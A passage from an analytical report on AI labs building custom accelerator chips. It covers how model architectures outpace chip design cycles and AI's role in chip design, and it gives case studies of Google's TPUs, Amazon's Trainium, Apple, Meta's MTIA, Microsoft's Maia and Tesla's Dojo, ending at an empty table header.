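If a lab matches OpenAI's fast pace of nine months to tape-out and needs another 9 to 12 months to reach production, the architecture will be at least a year and a half old when the chip enters volume use. The lab then needs several years of use to recover its money, and its researchers may redesign their models during that time.

The move to mixture-of-experts models shows what can go wrong. In 2023 many open models were dense, meaning they used all of their weights for every fragment of text. Meta's largest Llama 2 model, for instance, had 70 billion weights, which at one byte each would fit on a chip with 96 gigabytes of memory. In December 2024 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights that uses only about 37 billion of them for each fragment.

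Suppose a lab had designed a 96-gigabyte chip around the dense model and then adopted one like DeepSeek-V3. The new model needs about half as much arithmetic per fragment, but its weights alone fill seven chips, and the lab needs at least an eighth chip to hold users' conversations. The chips must also exchange data for every fragment, because the weights needed to process it are spread among them. A chip without fast links would be nearly useless for this, even if it calculated quickly. The lab would have paid for arithmetic units that it couldn't keep busy.

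Architects can protect against such changes by adding more memory, faster links and more programmable units than current models need. Each addition makes the chip more expensive and reduces its advantage over a GPU, which is already flexible. A lab can reduce the risk in two ways that a chip start-up can't. Its researchers can tell the hardware team what they are planning, and it can use an ageing chip for smaller models that still suit it. But if managers press researchers to keep designing models for a chip the lab already owns, its models may be worse.

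### How much AI speeds up chip design

A shorter chip design process would narrow the gap between chip and model development times, and AI labs are well placed to try to shorten it. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) attributes OpenAI's nine-month design process to its and Broadcom's use of AI to automate tasks, and reports that Anthropic wants Claude to learn to test chip designs. Research on how much AI helps with chip design is mixed.

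The best-known and most disputed result comes from *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, a 2021 Nature paper by Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google. It describes a system that places a chip's large blocks, mostly memory, one at a time. The system learns from a score that combines estimated wire length, wiring congestion and density. After training on earlier designs, it produced layouts in under six hours that the team judged as good as or better than those of human experts, who could take months.

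Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the unreleased parts of Google's system and tested it in 2023. They found that human experts and simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and mostly keeps the improvements, generally did better. Google's researchers replied that the San Diego group hadn't first trained the system on earlier designs and had used far less computing power. Nature attached a warning to Google's paper in 2023. After a review, it removed the warning in 2024 and published an addendum.

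Google also says it has used the system in three generations of its TPUs. On Trillium, a 2024 TPU, the system arranged 25 blocks, with wires 6.2% shorter than in the experts' versions. This is good evidence that the method helps inside Google, but the benefit is modest and concerns one part of the layout step.

In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that repeatedly rewrites and tests code, had found unnecessary bits in a TPU arithmetic circuit. Google's engineers checked the change and accepted it for a future chip, although ordinary design software would have caught the same saving later. AlphaEvolve also made an important kernel for Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened their training time by 1%. This kernel work may matter more to a lab, because a chip without CUDA is at less of a disadvantage if AI agents can write good kernels for unfamiliar hardware.

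Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of its 604 participants used AI in verification beyond trials, mostly to find the causes of faults and write tests, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly. Siemens counted older machine-learning methods as AI. Participants reported better productivity and faster debugging, yet first-silicon success fell to its lowest level in the same survey. The survey can't show whether AI prevented a larger fall.

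AI can shorten only part of the schedule. Verification takes 49% of a project, so halving it would make the project about a quarter shorter if nothing else changed. The foundry would still need months to make the wafers. Nvidia and other chip designers also use AI, so a lab gains on them only if AI speeds up its projects more than theirs. If AI helps everyone equally, merchant chips will improve faster too, and a late custom chip will lose its value sooner.

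## Technology firms whose chips lasted: Google, Amazon and Apple

Siemens' survey suggests that newcomers to chip design should expect faults and delays. Google, Amazon and Apple were all newcomers, and each now runs a large part of its business on chips it designed. All three started with modest chips and kept designing chips for a decade or more, although Apple's attempt to make its own modem took much longer than planned.

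### Google: a chip to avoid doubling its data centres

*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google had discussed special chips for its data centres since 2006, but the few programs that would have used them could run almost free on spare capacity. In 2013 Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, with neural networks recognising the speech, it would have to double its data centres, which would have been very expensive with ordinary processors. It therefore started an urgent project to build an inference chip, the first TPU, and bought GPUs for training. Google wanted the TPU to deliver ten times the performance of GPUs for the same money.

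The team designed, verified, built and installed the chip in 15 months, largely by leaving things out. The TPU plugged into Google's existing servers like a graphics card, and the server sent it instructions, so the chip didn't have to fetch its own. It had about a dozen instructions, and its control logic took up 2% of the silicon. Nearly two-thirds of the chip was memory, arithmetic units and the paths between them. The core was a grid of 65,536 multipliers that worked on short whole numbers, which take much less energy to multiply than the longer numbers GPUs used. The engineers also skipped most power-saving features, so at a tenth of its maximum load the TPU still drew 88% of its full power.

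Jouppi and colleagues measured the TPU on six programs that represented 95% of its work. Two were multilayer perceptrons, the simplest common kind of neural network, which made up 61% of the TPUs' use. Two were LSTMs, which handle sequences such as speech and text (29%), and two were convolutional networks, which mostly handle images (5%). They compared the TPU with Intel's Haswell server processor and Nvidia's K80 GPU, both of which Google had in its data centres in 2015. The table shows how many times better the TPU did.

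| Measure | Against Intel's Haswell | Against Nvidia's K80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed per chip, all six programs counted equally | 14.5 | 13.2 |
| Speed per chip, weighted by actual use | 29.2 | 15.3 |
| Performance per watt, whole server | 17–34 | 14–16 |
| Performance per watt, excluding the host server's power | 41–83 | 25–29 |

The TPU's advantage over the K80 varied widely around these averages. It ran one perceptron 60 times as fast, but it was no faster on one of the LSTMs. Much of its advantage came from answering quickly. A GPU is most efficient when it processes many requests together, but the developers of one program required 99% of answers to arrive within 7 milliseconds. Under that limit, the K80 reached only 37% of its maximum output, while the TPU reached 80%.

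But slow memory limited the TPU's speed. It could do 92 trillion operations per second at its peak but averaged about 21 trillion on the six programs, four of which spent much of their time waiting for memory. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that the K80's faster memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's speed, but the 15-month schedule left no time to design for it.

The choice of comparison chips favours the TPU. Its peak operations per watt of rated power were about 66 times the K80's, but only about 6.5 times those of the P40, which Nvidia released in 2016. Jouppi and colleagues replied that Google couldn't have bought a P40 in early 2015, that nobody knew how much of the P40's peak it would reach within the time limit, and that a TPU with better memory would also have been much faster. They also ran the Intel chip mostly on longer numbers. If shorter numbers had sped up all six programs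 as much as the one they tested, the TPU's advantage in the table would have fallen from 41–83 to 12–24.

Google also didn't publish what it paid for any of the chips, and Jouppi and colleagues used power as a stand-in for cost, so outsiders can't check whether the TPU met its target of ten times the performance for the money.

Even with these reservations, the gap was enormous. If a custom chip did the work of 15 merchant chips, the earlier example would break even at about 1,700 chips, compared with 50,000 if it only matched a merchant chip. No lab should expect such a gap today, because Nvidia now designs its data-centre GPUs around inference, which it had not yet done in 2015.

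### Eight generations of TPU

Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and transformers soon replaced the LSTMs that had made up 29% of the workload on Google's TPUs. This change could have made a more specialized chip obsolete, but transformers, like LSTMs, consist mostly of matrix multiplication, and Google had already moved on to a new generation of TPUs.

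| Year | Chip | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | First TPU | Inference only |
| 2017 | TPU v2 | Training as well; high-bandwidth memory; up to 256 chips linked together |
| 2018 | TPU v3 | Liquid cooling; up to 1,024 chips linked together |
| 2021 | TPU v4 | Up to 4,096 chips, linked through optical switches |
| 2023 | TPU v5e and v5p | A cheaper version and a more powerful one |
| 2024 | Trillium | Twice the memory of v5e |
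| 2025 | Ironwood | Up to 9,216 chips; designed with inference in mind |
| 2026 | TPU 8t and 8i | Separate chips for training and inference |

Google took on harder chip designs gradually. It moved to training and high-bandwidth memory only after the first TPU had been running for about two years, and split the line into two specialised chips only after another decade or so of experience.

Broadcom has been Google's main design partner for most of this time and supplies the high-speed circuits that connect the chips. The Information reported in 2023 that Google executives had discussed dropping Broadcom because of its prices. Google has since brought in the Taiwanese chip company MediaTek as a second partner, which gives it an alternative in price negotiations. Google took about ten years to get that alternative, so a lab building its first chip will probably have to accept its design partner's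 terms for some time.

Google has rented TPUs to outside companies through its cloud since 2018. In *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (2026), Haranas reports that Google Cloud now has more than 100 significant TPU customers, including Anthropic. Google has also begun installing TPU systems in customers' own data centres and offering them through other providers, including Oracle. Google Cloud's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $30.7 billion, up 103% on a year earlier. Thomas Kurian, Google Cloud's chief executive, called sales of TPU systems "a meaningful contributor" to that growth, though he attributed most of the revenue to the ordinary cloud platform.

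Google clearly passes the tests of production work and later generations. About three-quarters of its computing power comes from TPUs, so it depends much less on Nvidia than its rivals do, although it still needs Broadcom and TSMC. The evidence on cost is indirect. Google could buy Nvidia's chips for all its work if they were cheaper, but after 11 years it still chooses TPUs for most of it. Outside customers who could rent GPUs also use TPUs for at least some of their work.

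### A leading AI lab inside a chip designer

Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, trains and runs them on TPUs. It is the only leading AI lab in a company with a long record of designing accelerators, so its experience is the closest available evidence on what an AI lab gains from having its own chips.

Google's experience shows that a company can build leading models without relying on Nvidia, and that researchers and chip engineers can work together usefully over many years. Section 2 discussed the risk that managers might force researchers to use a poor chip. This hasn't visibly held Google back, although Google would be unlikely to publicise it if it had.

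Google's experience doesn't show that owning chips makes a lab's models better. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with Google at the frontier using hardware they mostly rent, and Anthropic rents some of it from Google. A lab can therefore get many of the benefits of a TPU without designing one.

Google had been installing TPUs for eight years when it released the first Gemini model in 2023. By then it had its own data centres, networks and compilers, and an advertising business that paid for them all. An independent lab would be adding a chip team after building leading models on other firms' hardware, and Google's experience doesn't show how hard that is.

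### Amazon: from networking cards to Trainium

Amazon bought the Israeli chip start-up Annapurna Labs in January 2015, reportedly for about $350 million. Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, rented out servers, but the software that handled networking, storage and security used up part of each server's processor. Annapurna's engineers moved that work to separate chips on cards that Amazon calls Nitro, so AWS could rent out nearly all of the processor. Customers didn't have to change any software or even know the chips were there.

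Customers had to do more work to use Amazon's next chips. Graviton, introduced in 2018, is a general-purpose processor based on designs from Arm, the British company whose technology runs most phones. Customers had to prepare their programs for a new type of processor, which is often a small job. Amazon introduced Inferentia, an inference accelerator, in 2019. It announced Trainium, which can also train models, in 2020 and began renting it out widely in 2022. Customers who had tuned their code for Nvidia's CUDA software had to adapt it to Amazon's software to use Inferentia or Trainium.

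Peter DeSantis, a senior vice president at Amazon, told a conference in September 2026 that each step in this sequence came from trying to solve a problem customers had brought to AWS (Amazon, 2026). The company says its designers work from data on its own and its customers' real workloads, not from benchmarks. Companies tend to make their past look more orderly than it was, but the order of the chips fits this account. Amazon began with a problem it understood completely and could solve without anyone else's cooperation.

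Few customers used the AI chips at first. Business Insider reported in 2024, citing an internal Amazon document, that AWS customers had used Trainium 0.5% as much as Nvidia's GPUs the year before, and Inferentia 2.7% as much. Graviton did far better. Chief executive Andy Jassy wrote in Amazon's April 2026 shareholder letter that 98% of the 1,000 largest customers of its server-rental service now use Graviton. He also acknowledged that virtually all AI work so far had run on Nvidia's chips.

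The contrast suggests that the software burden held back Amazon's accelerators, since Amazon designed both kinds of chip and sold them to many of the same customers. Graviton also faced easier competition. Intel was years late with a new manufacturing process when Graviton appeared, while Trainium had to compete with Nvidia, which had not slowed down.

Demand for Trainium has since grown quickly. Jassy wrote that the second generation had largely sold out, the third was nearly fully subscribed, and customers had already reserved a large part of the fourth, about 18 months before its general release. Amazon (2026) reported that its data centres had received more than 2.1 million AI chips over 12 months, more than half of them Trainium. According to Millward's *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (2026), Jassy told investors that by October AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds. That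 is about 2.3 million a year, including Nvidia's.

Much of the growth comes from a few very large buyers and from Amazon itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to using gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Amazon also runs Bedrock, a service that lets businesses use models from many developers, and Jassy wrote that most of Bedrock's inference runs on Trainium. Bedrock's customers send requests to a model, so they don't have to rewrite any code for the chip. Amazon has in effect created its own demand for a chip that outside customers were slow to adopt.

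Amazon's revenue figures are harder to interpret. Its chip business passed an annual run rate (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of $25 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to a company statement reprinted by StorageNewsletter (2026). That figure covers Nitro and Graviton as well as Trainium, so it doesn't show how much the accelerators earn. It also counts what customers pay to rent the chips through AWS. Jassy estimated in April that a separate company selling the same year's chips outright would have a run rate of about $50 billion, but his estimate is based on prices that Amazon hasn't had to charge.

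Amazon's claims about savings need similar care. Jassy said the second Trainium's price-performance, the work a customer gets per dollar, was about 30% better than that of comparable GPUs, and the third generation's was 30–40% better than the second's. But Amazon sets the rental prices of both Trainium and the GPUs, so it can make Trainium look like better value by accepting a lower margin on it. The same problem applies to Jassy's statement, reported by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026), that customers using Graviton and Trainium had saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter.

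Amazon's own savings matter more to a lab. Jassy expects Trainium, at scale, to save Amazon tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending and to add several percentage points to its operating margins on inference. Amazon hasn't published the costs behind that forecast, but it is investing heavily on the strength of it. It also plans to sell Trainium to customers for use outside AWS, as TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) reports. Those sales, which should begin in late 2027, will be a better test of the chip's value, because buyers will be able to compare its price with that of Nvidia's chips without Amazon setting both prices.

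Amazon therefore passes the production test and has kept releasing new generations, but the evidence that it passes the cost test comes from Amazon itself. It has reduced its dependence on Nvidia less than the number of chips suggests. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia still supplied most of Amazon's computing power at the end of 2025, because one recent Nvidia GPU does more work than one Trainium chip. In 2026 Amazon said it would deploy more than a million additional Nvidia GPUs.

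### Apple: phone chips, Mac chips and a slow modem

Apple also entered chip design through an acquisition, paying $278 million in 2008 for PA Semi, a start-up of about 150 people that specialised in low-power processors. The first result was the A4, which appeared in the iPad and the iPhone 4 in 2010. It was a cautious design that used a processor core licensed from Arm. Samsung, which had supplied the processors for earlier iPhones, manufactured the chip.

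Apple took over more of the chip design with each generation. The A6, in 2012, had a processor core designed by Apple, and the A7 a year later was the first 64-bit processor in a smartphone. Apple introduced its own graphics processor in 2017. Each new iPhone needed a new chip, so the team had a fixed deadline every year. It also had tens of millions of iPhone customers, who mostly didn't care who had designed the processor.

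The M1, which Apple put into its Macs in November 2020, built on ten years of this work. It replaced Intel's processors and gave the first Macs that used it better performance and much longer battery life. Apple also wrote software that translated programs made for Intel's chips, so most of them ran on the new Macs without changes. It could do this because it controlled the operating system and the developer tools. Like Graviton, the M1 benefited from Intel's manufacturing delays. Apple finished moving its Mac range to its own chips in 2023.

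Apple had much more trouble with the modem, the chip that connects a phone to the mobile network. It bought modems from Qualcomm, sued Qualcomm in 2017 over its patent fees, and switched to Intel's modems for the iPhones it released in 2018. Intel struggled to produce a 5G version. In April 2019 Apple settled with Qualcomm and went back to buying from it, and Intel announced it was leaving the smartphone modem business. In July Apple agreed to buy most of that business for $1 billion. The deal brought Apple about 2,200 employees and many patents.

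Apple reportedly aimed to have its own modem ready for the 2023 iPhones. The Wall Street Journal reported that in tests in late 2022 the prototype was too slow and prone to overheating, and that its circuit board would have taken up half an iPhone. Apple extended its contract with Qualcomm to cover phones released up to 2026. Its first modem, the C1, appeared in February 2025 in the iPhone 16e, a cheaper model, more than five years after the deal with Intel. A faster version followed that autumn in the iPhone Air, but the other iPhones released that autumn still had Qualcomm's modems.

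Apple had money, experienced engineers, and demand for more than 200 million modems a year, but it couldn't make the first version simple. A modem has to work with hundreds of mobile networks around the world, each with its own equipment and settings, and has to support older standards as well as 5G. With the A4 and the M1, Apple could change either the chip or the software when something didn't fit, but it couldn't get the world's phone companies to change their networks to suit its modem.

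An accelerator for a lab's own models is more like the A4 in this respect, because the lab can adjust its model or software to suit the chip. The modem shows the risk of having to meet requirements set by others, and a consumer device has more of these requirements than an accelerator, including those of mobile networks and radio regulators.

Apple's processors meet the tests of being used in production and being followed by later generations as clearly as Google's do. They ended Apple's dependence on Intel, but Apple now relies on TSMC to manufacture them. Apple doesn't publish what its chips cost, and the savings would be hard to separate from the extra sales that better phones and computers bring in. Apple's modem was in production by 2025 but hadn't replaced Qualcomm's modems at that point.

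### What the three shared, and what a lab has

The three companies had several advantages in common. OpenAI, the independent lab furthest along with its own chip, has only some of them.

| Condition | Google | Amazon | Apple | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Captive demand | Search and voice search, later Gemini | AWS's own servers, later Bedrock | Every iPhone | Inference for ChatGPT and its other products |
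| Simple first chip | Inference card for existing servers | Networking chip | Licensed processor core | Inference only, but a large and complex chip |
| Many generations | Eight since 2015 | Three of Trainium, with a fourth on the way | New phone chips nearly every year since 2010 | One so far |
| Patient funding | Advertising profits | Retail and cloud profits | iPhone profits | Investors and growing revenue |

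Captive demand is the condition OpenAI meets best, and it spares the company the software problem that slowed Trainium and Inferentia. But Apple's modem shows that captive demand isn't enough by itself. Meta and Microsoft also have huge computing workloads of their own, yet they use their in-house chips only in small numbers.

A lab that wants to run its main models on its own chip can no longer start with a simple one. The largest of the six programs that Jouppi and colleagues measured in their 2017 paper on Google's first TPU had 100 million weights, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion, about 6,700 times as many. The first TPU worked with ordinary memory and no fast links to other chips, but an accelerator for today's large models needs high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging and fast links from the start. OpenAI has limited its first chip to inference, as Google did, which removes some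 of the work. Its hardware chief, Richard Ho, co-wrote the 2017 paper, and it has hired Broadcom, which has worked on many generations of TPU. Their experience can help OpenAI avoid mistakes that a new team would make.

It is too early to judge OpenAI on later generations of its chips. Amazon's experience suggests the wait might be about five years, the time between the release of Inferentia and that of the second Trainium, its first accelerator to attract very large orders. During those years Nitro and Graviton were already useful, so the chip team could justify its budget even while customers ignored its accelerators. A lab with a single chip project would have no other useful chips to justify its budget during such a wait.

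Amazon can also keep funding an unsuccessful chip for longer than an AI lab can. Amazon (2026) reported that its operations brought in $168.3 billion of cash in the 12 months to September 2026. It spent more than that on data centres and other equipment, leaving a net outflow of $42.4 billion. Investors tolerate this partly because Amazon could cut its spending and have cash left over again. A lab that depends on raising money has to keep convincing investors that its chip is worth continuing, and they may lose patience after one bad generation.

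All three companies also entered when they could replace suppliers whose chips were poorly suited to the work or whose progress had slowed. In 2015, Google was competing with chips that Intel and Nvidia had designed for other purposes. Amazon's Graviton and Apple's M1 replaced Intel processors when Intel was struggling. An AI lab has to beat Nvidia at the work Nvidia now cares about most, so the slow start of Amazon's Trainium is probably a better guide to the lab's prospects than the first TPU's 15-fold lead.

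Google and Amazon's success also weakens the case for a lab's own chip, because a lab can now use TPUs or Trainium instead. The break-even calculation used the price of a merchant chip as P, but a lab should compare its design with the cheapest way to get the same work done. If an alternative offers 30% better price-performance than a $40,000 merchant chip, as Jassy claims for the second Trainium, the lab could buy the same work for about $30,800. If its own chip costs $20,000 and performs 80% as well as the merchant chip, it then saves about $4,600 per chip instead of $12,000, and the break-even point rises from about 83,000 chips to about 217,000. OpenAI's plans are large enough to pass that point, but another lab's may not be.

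## Technology firms whose chips came late or were cancelled: Meta, Microsoft and Tesla

Meta, Microsoft and Tesla all had money and large computing workloads of their own when they began designing data-centre accelerators, around 2019 and 2020. Meta dropped its first chip before using it widely. Microsoft took about seven years to get one into its main products. Tesla closed its programme in 2025, then revived part of it a few months later.

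### Meta: chips for feeds and advertising

Meta's feeds and advertising rely on recommendation models, which predict how likely each user is to respond to a post or an advert. These models spend much of their time looking up stored numbers about users and items, so they need a lot of memory but less arithmetic than a language model. In 2020 Meta began designing an inference chip for them, the first in a line it calls MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator).

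Reuters reported in 2023 that Meta had abandoned the chip's planned rollout in 2022 and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs instead. It later reported, again from unnamed sources, that the chip had done badly in a small trial. Meta's engineers gave a milder account of its weaknesses in May 2023. They wrote that the chip ran simple and medium-sized recommendation models more efficiently than a GPU, but that they hadn't yet optimised it for the most complex ones. GPUs could run all of them, and could also train models and run generative AI, which became urgent for Meta after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In January 2024 chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100s by the end of that year.

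Meta kept its chip team, though, and announced a second MTIA chip in April 2024. It was still modest, drawing 90 watts and using the same kind of memory as phones and laptops, so Meta didn't have to compete for scarce HBM. In 2025 Meta's engineers reported that it cost 44% less to own and run than GPUs. The comparison is Meta's own and concerns recommendation models, which don't suit GPUs especially well. But Meta had chosen a task on which its chip could beat GPUs, and by March 2026 it had deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips. They still made up a small part of its computing power, because each has less than a fifth of an H100's peak speed.

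Meta found training chips harder to build. *MTIA 300* (Krishnamurthy and Bland, 2026) describes the company's first, which has built-in network connections so that it can exchange data with other chips without separate network cards. Meta optimised it for training recommendation models, not the large language models that take up most of an AI lab's training budget. The Information reported in February 2026 that Meta had dropped its most advanced training chip, which was meant for large language models, after struggling with the design, and had turned to a simpler one.

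Meta's plans are now much larger than anything it has installed. *Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Meta would start producing another MTIA chip that month and roughly double its computing capacity. By mid-September Meta was also testing a later chip, the MTIA 450 or Arke, and aiming for 14 gigawatts of capacity by 2027, according to *Meta to deploy custom Arke and Astrid AI chips in 2027* (The News International, 2026). *Meta Can Save $8.5 Billion in 2027* (Duprey, 2026) takes its savings figure from a bank's forecast. That much money would pay for several chip designs a year, but the forecast depends on chips that Meta has yet to install in volume and on a guess about what Nvidia would otherwise have charged.

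MTIA passes the production test and the test of later generations. It probably passes the cost test for recommendation models, but nobody outside Meta can yet tell whether it will for language models. MTIA has done little so far to reduce Meta's dependence on suppliers. It works alongside the Nvidia GPUs that Meta buys (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining MTIA*), and in 2026 Meta also agreed to buy AMD's chips and rent Google's TPUs.

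### Microsoft: a first chip for the wrong kind of model

Microsoft announced its first accelerator, Maia 100, in November 2023. According to ITPro's *Microsoft unveils Maia 200 accelerator, claiming better performance per dollar*, the company wanted the chip to run its Copilot AI assistant and the service through which it sells OpenAI's models, and also to train models.

Little of that happened. The Information reported in June 2025 that Microsoft was still only testing Maia 100 internally, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft’s Braga AI chip faces six-month delay, trails Nvidia’s Blackwell*. The design dated from 2019, and Microsoft had intended it for processing images. *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025), a survey of low-precision arithmetic, describes the chip as a joint design with OpenAI. If the 2019 date is right, OpenAI can only have influenced the later stages.

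The same article reported that mass production of Maia 100's successor, code-named Braga, had slipped by at least six months, into 2026. Microsoft had hoped to install the chip in 2025. During development, Microsoft added features that OpenAI had asked for, and these made the chip unstable in simulation. Managers still refused to move the deadline, and some teams lost up to 20% of their members under the pressure, according to TechSpot. Microsoft had also scrapped a separate training chip early in 2024.

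All of this comes from three unnamed people involved in the project, according to Reuters' *Microsoft's next-gen AI chip production delayed to 2026, The Information reports* (2025). Microsoft did not immediately reply to Reuters. People who have been through a bad project may judge its managers harshly, but later events support the main point about timing. Microsoft launched the chip as Maia 200 on January 26, 2026, and Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s Latest AI Chip to Reduce Reliance on Nvidia* (2026) reported that the first ones were on their way to data centres in Iowa.

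The sources had also expected the chip to fall well short of Blackwell, the GPU that Nvidia released in late 2024. That was only partly right. Maia 200 can do about 10,000 trillion calculations a second on 4-bit numbers, which are often precise enough for inference. That is about as fast as the original Blackwell, and Maia 200 draws less power, but it is only about half as fast on the more precise numbers common in training. By the time it arrived, Nvidia was also selling an improved Blackwell with about 50% more 4-bit speed. Microsoft's launch announcement, *Maia 200*, compares the chip's specifications with those of Amazon's and Google's accelerators but not Nvidia's.

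### What Microsoft has measured

In *Maia 200*, a technical paper by Microsoft's engineers, Xu, Heddes and colleagues (2026) timed 6,143 matrix multiplications of different sizes on the chip itself. The chip reached up to 99.7% of its peak speed when arithmetic set the limit, but only a little over half of the memory's peak when memory did. The memory result matters more for a chatbot, because memory usually limits inference.

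They also ran a complete model, the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5. After 16,384 tokens of earlier text, Maia 200 generated 2,434 tokens a second, more than 70% of the maximum they had estimated. The chip's memory could deliver all of the model's weights fewer than 500 times a second, so the figure is presumably the total for many requests served at once. The test is a useful check that the chip and its software work. But Microsoft built Maia 200 for models with trillions of weights, which run across many chips, and the paper has no comparable result for one of those.

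Xu and colleagues write in the paper that Maia 200 outperforms comparable GPUs but that they chose not to publish a comparison. Citing internal data, they claim it saves 30% of the total cost, and 15% of the energy, compared with any other accelerator Microsoft has. The launch announcement had claimed 30% better performance per dollar, which lowers the cost of a given job by only 23%, whereas a 30% lower cost means 43% more work per dollar. Either the chip improved between January and August or Microsoft uses the number loosely. Both savings would pass the cost test if they include the cost of designing the chip, but Microsoft doesn't specify whether they do.

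Maia 200 now runs Microsoft Copilot and supports the company's own model team, and Microsoft plans to add GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant, and the Foundry service by the end of 2026 (Peddie, 2026, *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference*). Microsoft hasn't disclosed what share of its AI work the chip does. Maia 200 passes the production test because Copilot is a product with real users, but Nvidia still supplied most of Microsoft's computing power at the end of 2025.

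### The third Maia

In October 2026 Microsoft announced Maia 300, with production use due to begin in 2027. *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator* (Deutscher, 2026) compares it with Rubin, Nvidia's newest GPU. The two have the same amount of memory, but Maia 300's is about 20% slower. Microsoft expects a rack of 96 Maia 300s to produce about seven times as many tokens as a rack of 48 Maia 200s. It also claims 40% more tokens per megawatt than "leading GPU-based systems".

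Microsoft doesn't name those GPU systems, and InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that engineers have challenged the claim. If Microsoft was comparing Maia 300 with Blackwell, much of the advantage may disappear against Rubin, which Nvidia is already shipping.

The scale of the commitment is easier to assess. Microsoft intends Maia to become the main system for inference in its own products, and plans to install several gigawatts of it. By Peddie's figures each chip draws about 1.7 kilowatts with its share of the rack, so one gigawatt would power roughly 575,000 chips, before cooling and other losses in the building. Microsoft would hardly plan this if its internal figures for Maia 200 were bad, although a plan is easy to cut. (Microsoft also has rights to OpenAI's chip designs, so it has an alternative if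 Maia disappoints.)

Microsoft has kept to its schedule better than Braga's delay suggested. The Information had reported plans for three successors to Maia 100, due in 2025, 2026 and 2027. TrendForce's *Microsoft Reportedly Eyes 2027 Interim AI Chip Amid In-House Design Delays* (2025) cites a later report by The Information, after the delay, that Microsoft was considering an interim chip made from two Bragas. Microsoft has announced neither that chip nor the one due in 2026. It seems to have skipped a generation and kept the 2027 date for the last chip, which The Information's sources had expected to be the first to compete with Nvidia on performance per watt.

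Skipping a generation means relying on the existing chip for longer. Microsoft's Maia chief told Techzine that Maia 200 should stay useful for four or five years. That is plausible for chips Microsoft has already paid for, but it will probably stop making sense to order more before then.

### Tesla: the rise and fall of Dojo

Tesla had already built one successful chip when it started on another. In 2019 it replaced the Nvidia hardware in its cars with its own inference chip, which runs its driver-assistance software. Pete Bannon, an engineer who helped lead the work, had joined Apple when it bought PA Semi. Like Apple with its phone chips, Tesla had a guaranteed use for the chip in every car it sold.

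Dojo was meant to train the driving software on video from Tesla's cars. In 2021 Tesla presented the D1 chip, which had 354 small processors, each with its own fast memory. Tesla joined 25 of these chips into a single tile and planned to link 120 tiles into one machine. The chips could pass data to their neighbours very quickly but had no HBM, so larger stores of data had to come in from the edges of the machine. A whole tile had about 11 gigabytes of memory on its chips, while a single H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM. Tesla's programmers therefore had to plan carefully how data would flow through the machine, using software that only Tesla was developing.

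Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors in July 2023 that Tesla would spend more than $1 billion on Dojo by the end of 2024. On the same call he said Tesla might not need Dojo if Nvidia could deliver enough GPUs. Nvidia's deliveries improved. In August 2024 Musk expected Dojo to provide the equivalent of about 8,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs by the end of the year. The Nvidia cluster at Tesla's Texas factory reached the equivalent of 67,000 by mid-2025.

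In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that Tesla was disbanding the Dojo team and that Bannon was leaving. About 20 team members had recently left for DensityAI, a start-up founded by former Tesla engineers. Musk confirmed the closure on X, writing that it made no sense for Tesla to divide its resources between two quite different chip designs. He said the coming AI5 and AI6 chips would be excellent for inference and at least fairly good for training, which made the second Dojo chip "an evolutionary dead end". Tesla would use the same chips in cars, robots and data centres, with many AI6 chips on one board doing Dojo's job.

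Tesla's plan for a single chip family lasted about five months. In January 2026 Musk said Tesla would restart work on a third Dojo chip, now that the design of AI5 was in good shape. The roadmap Tesla published in November, described in ServerNews' *Tesla сообщила о планах по выпуску ИИ-ускорителей SI и Dojo 3* (2026), again has separate chips for inference (the fifth and sixth generations of the car chip, now called SI5 and SI6) and training (Dojo 3). Tesla intends Dojo 3 for use in space, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap*, so it isn't a direct replacement for the machine Tesla abandoned.

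Part of the shared design survives, since the first AI5 chips will go to both Tesla's humanoid robots and its training clusters, as EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw* reports. In 2024 Musk expected AI5 around the end of 2025, so it is about a year late. Lee (2026), in *Tesla doubles down on custom AI chips*, reports Musk's claim that AI5 could deliver two to three times the performance per watt of Nvidia's products at perhaps 10% of the cost. The claim is about cars and robots, where Tesla can leave out everything its own software doesn't use, so we can't infer from it how AI5 will compare in a data centre, where Nvidia is strongest.

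Dojo fails nearly every test. It did some production work, but Tesla never published its cost, cancelled the second generation and kept buying Nvidia's GPUs in far larger numbers. Tesla's car chips pass the tests of production and later generations, and they ended the company's dependence on Nvidia inside the car. These opposite results suggest that the type of work mattered more than Tesla's skill at chip design. The car chip had one fixed job and a strict power limit, while Dojo had to keep up with changing training methods and with Nvidia GPUs that improved every year.

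### Why the chips were late

Companies rarely explain their failures in detail, so much of the evidence comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. The table lists the causes separately and gives the source of each account.

| Cause | What happened | Who says so |
| --- | --- | --- |
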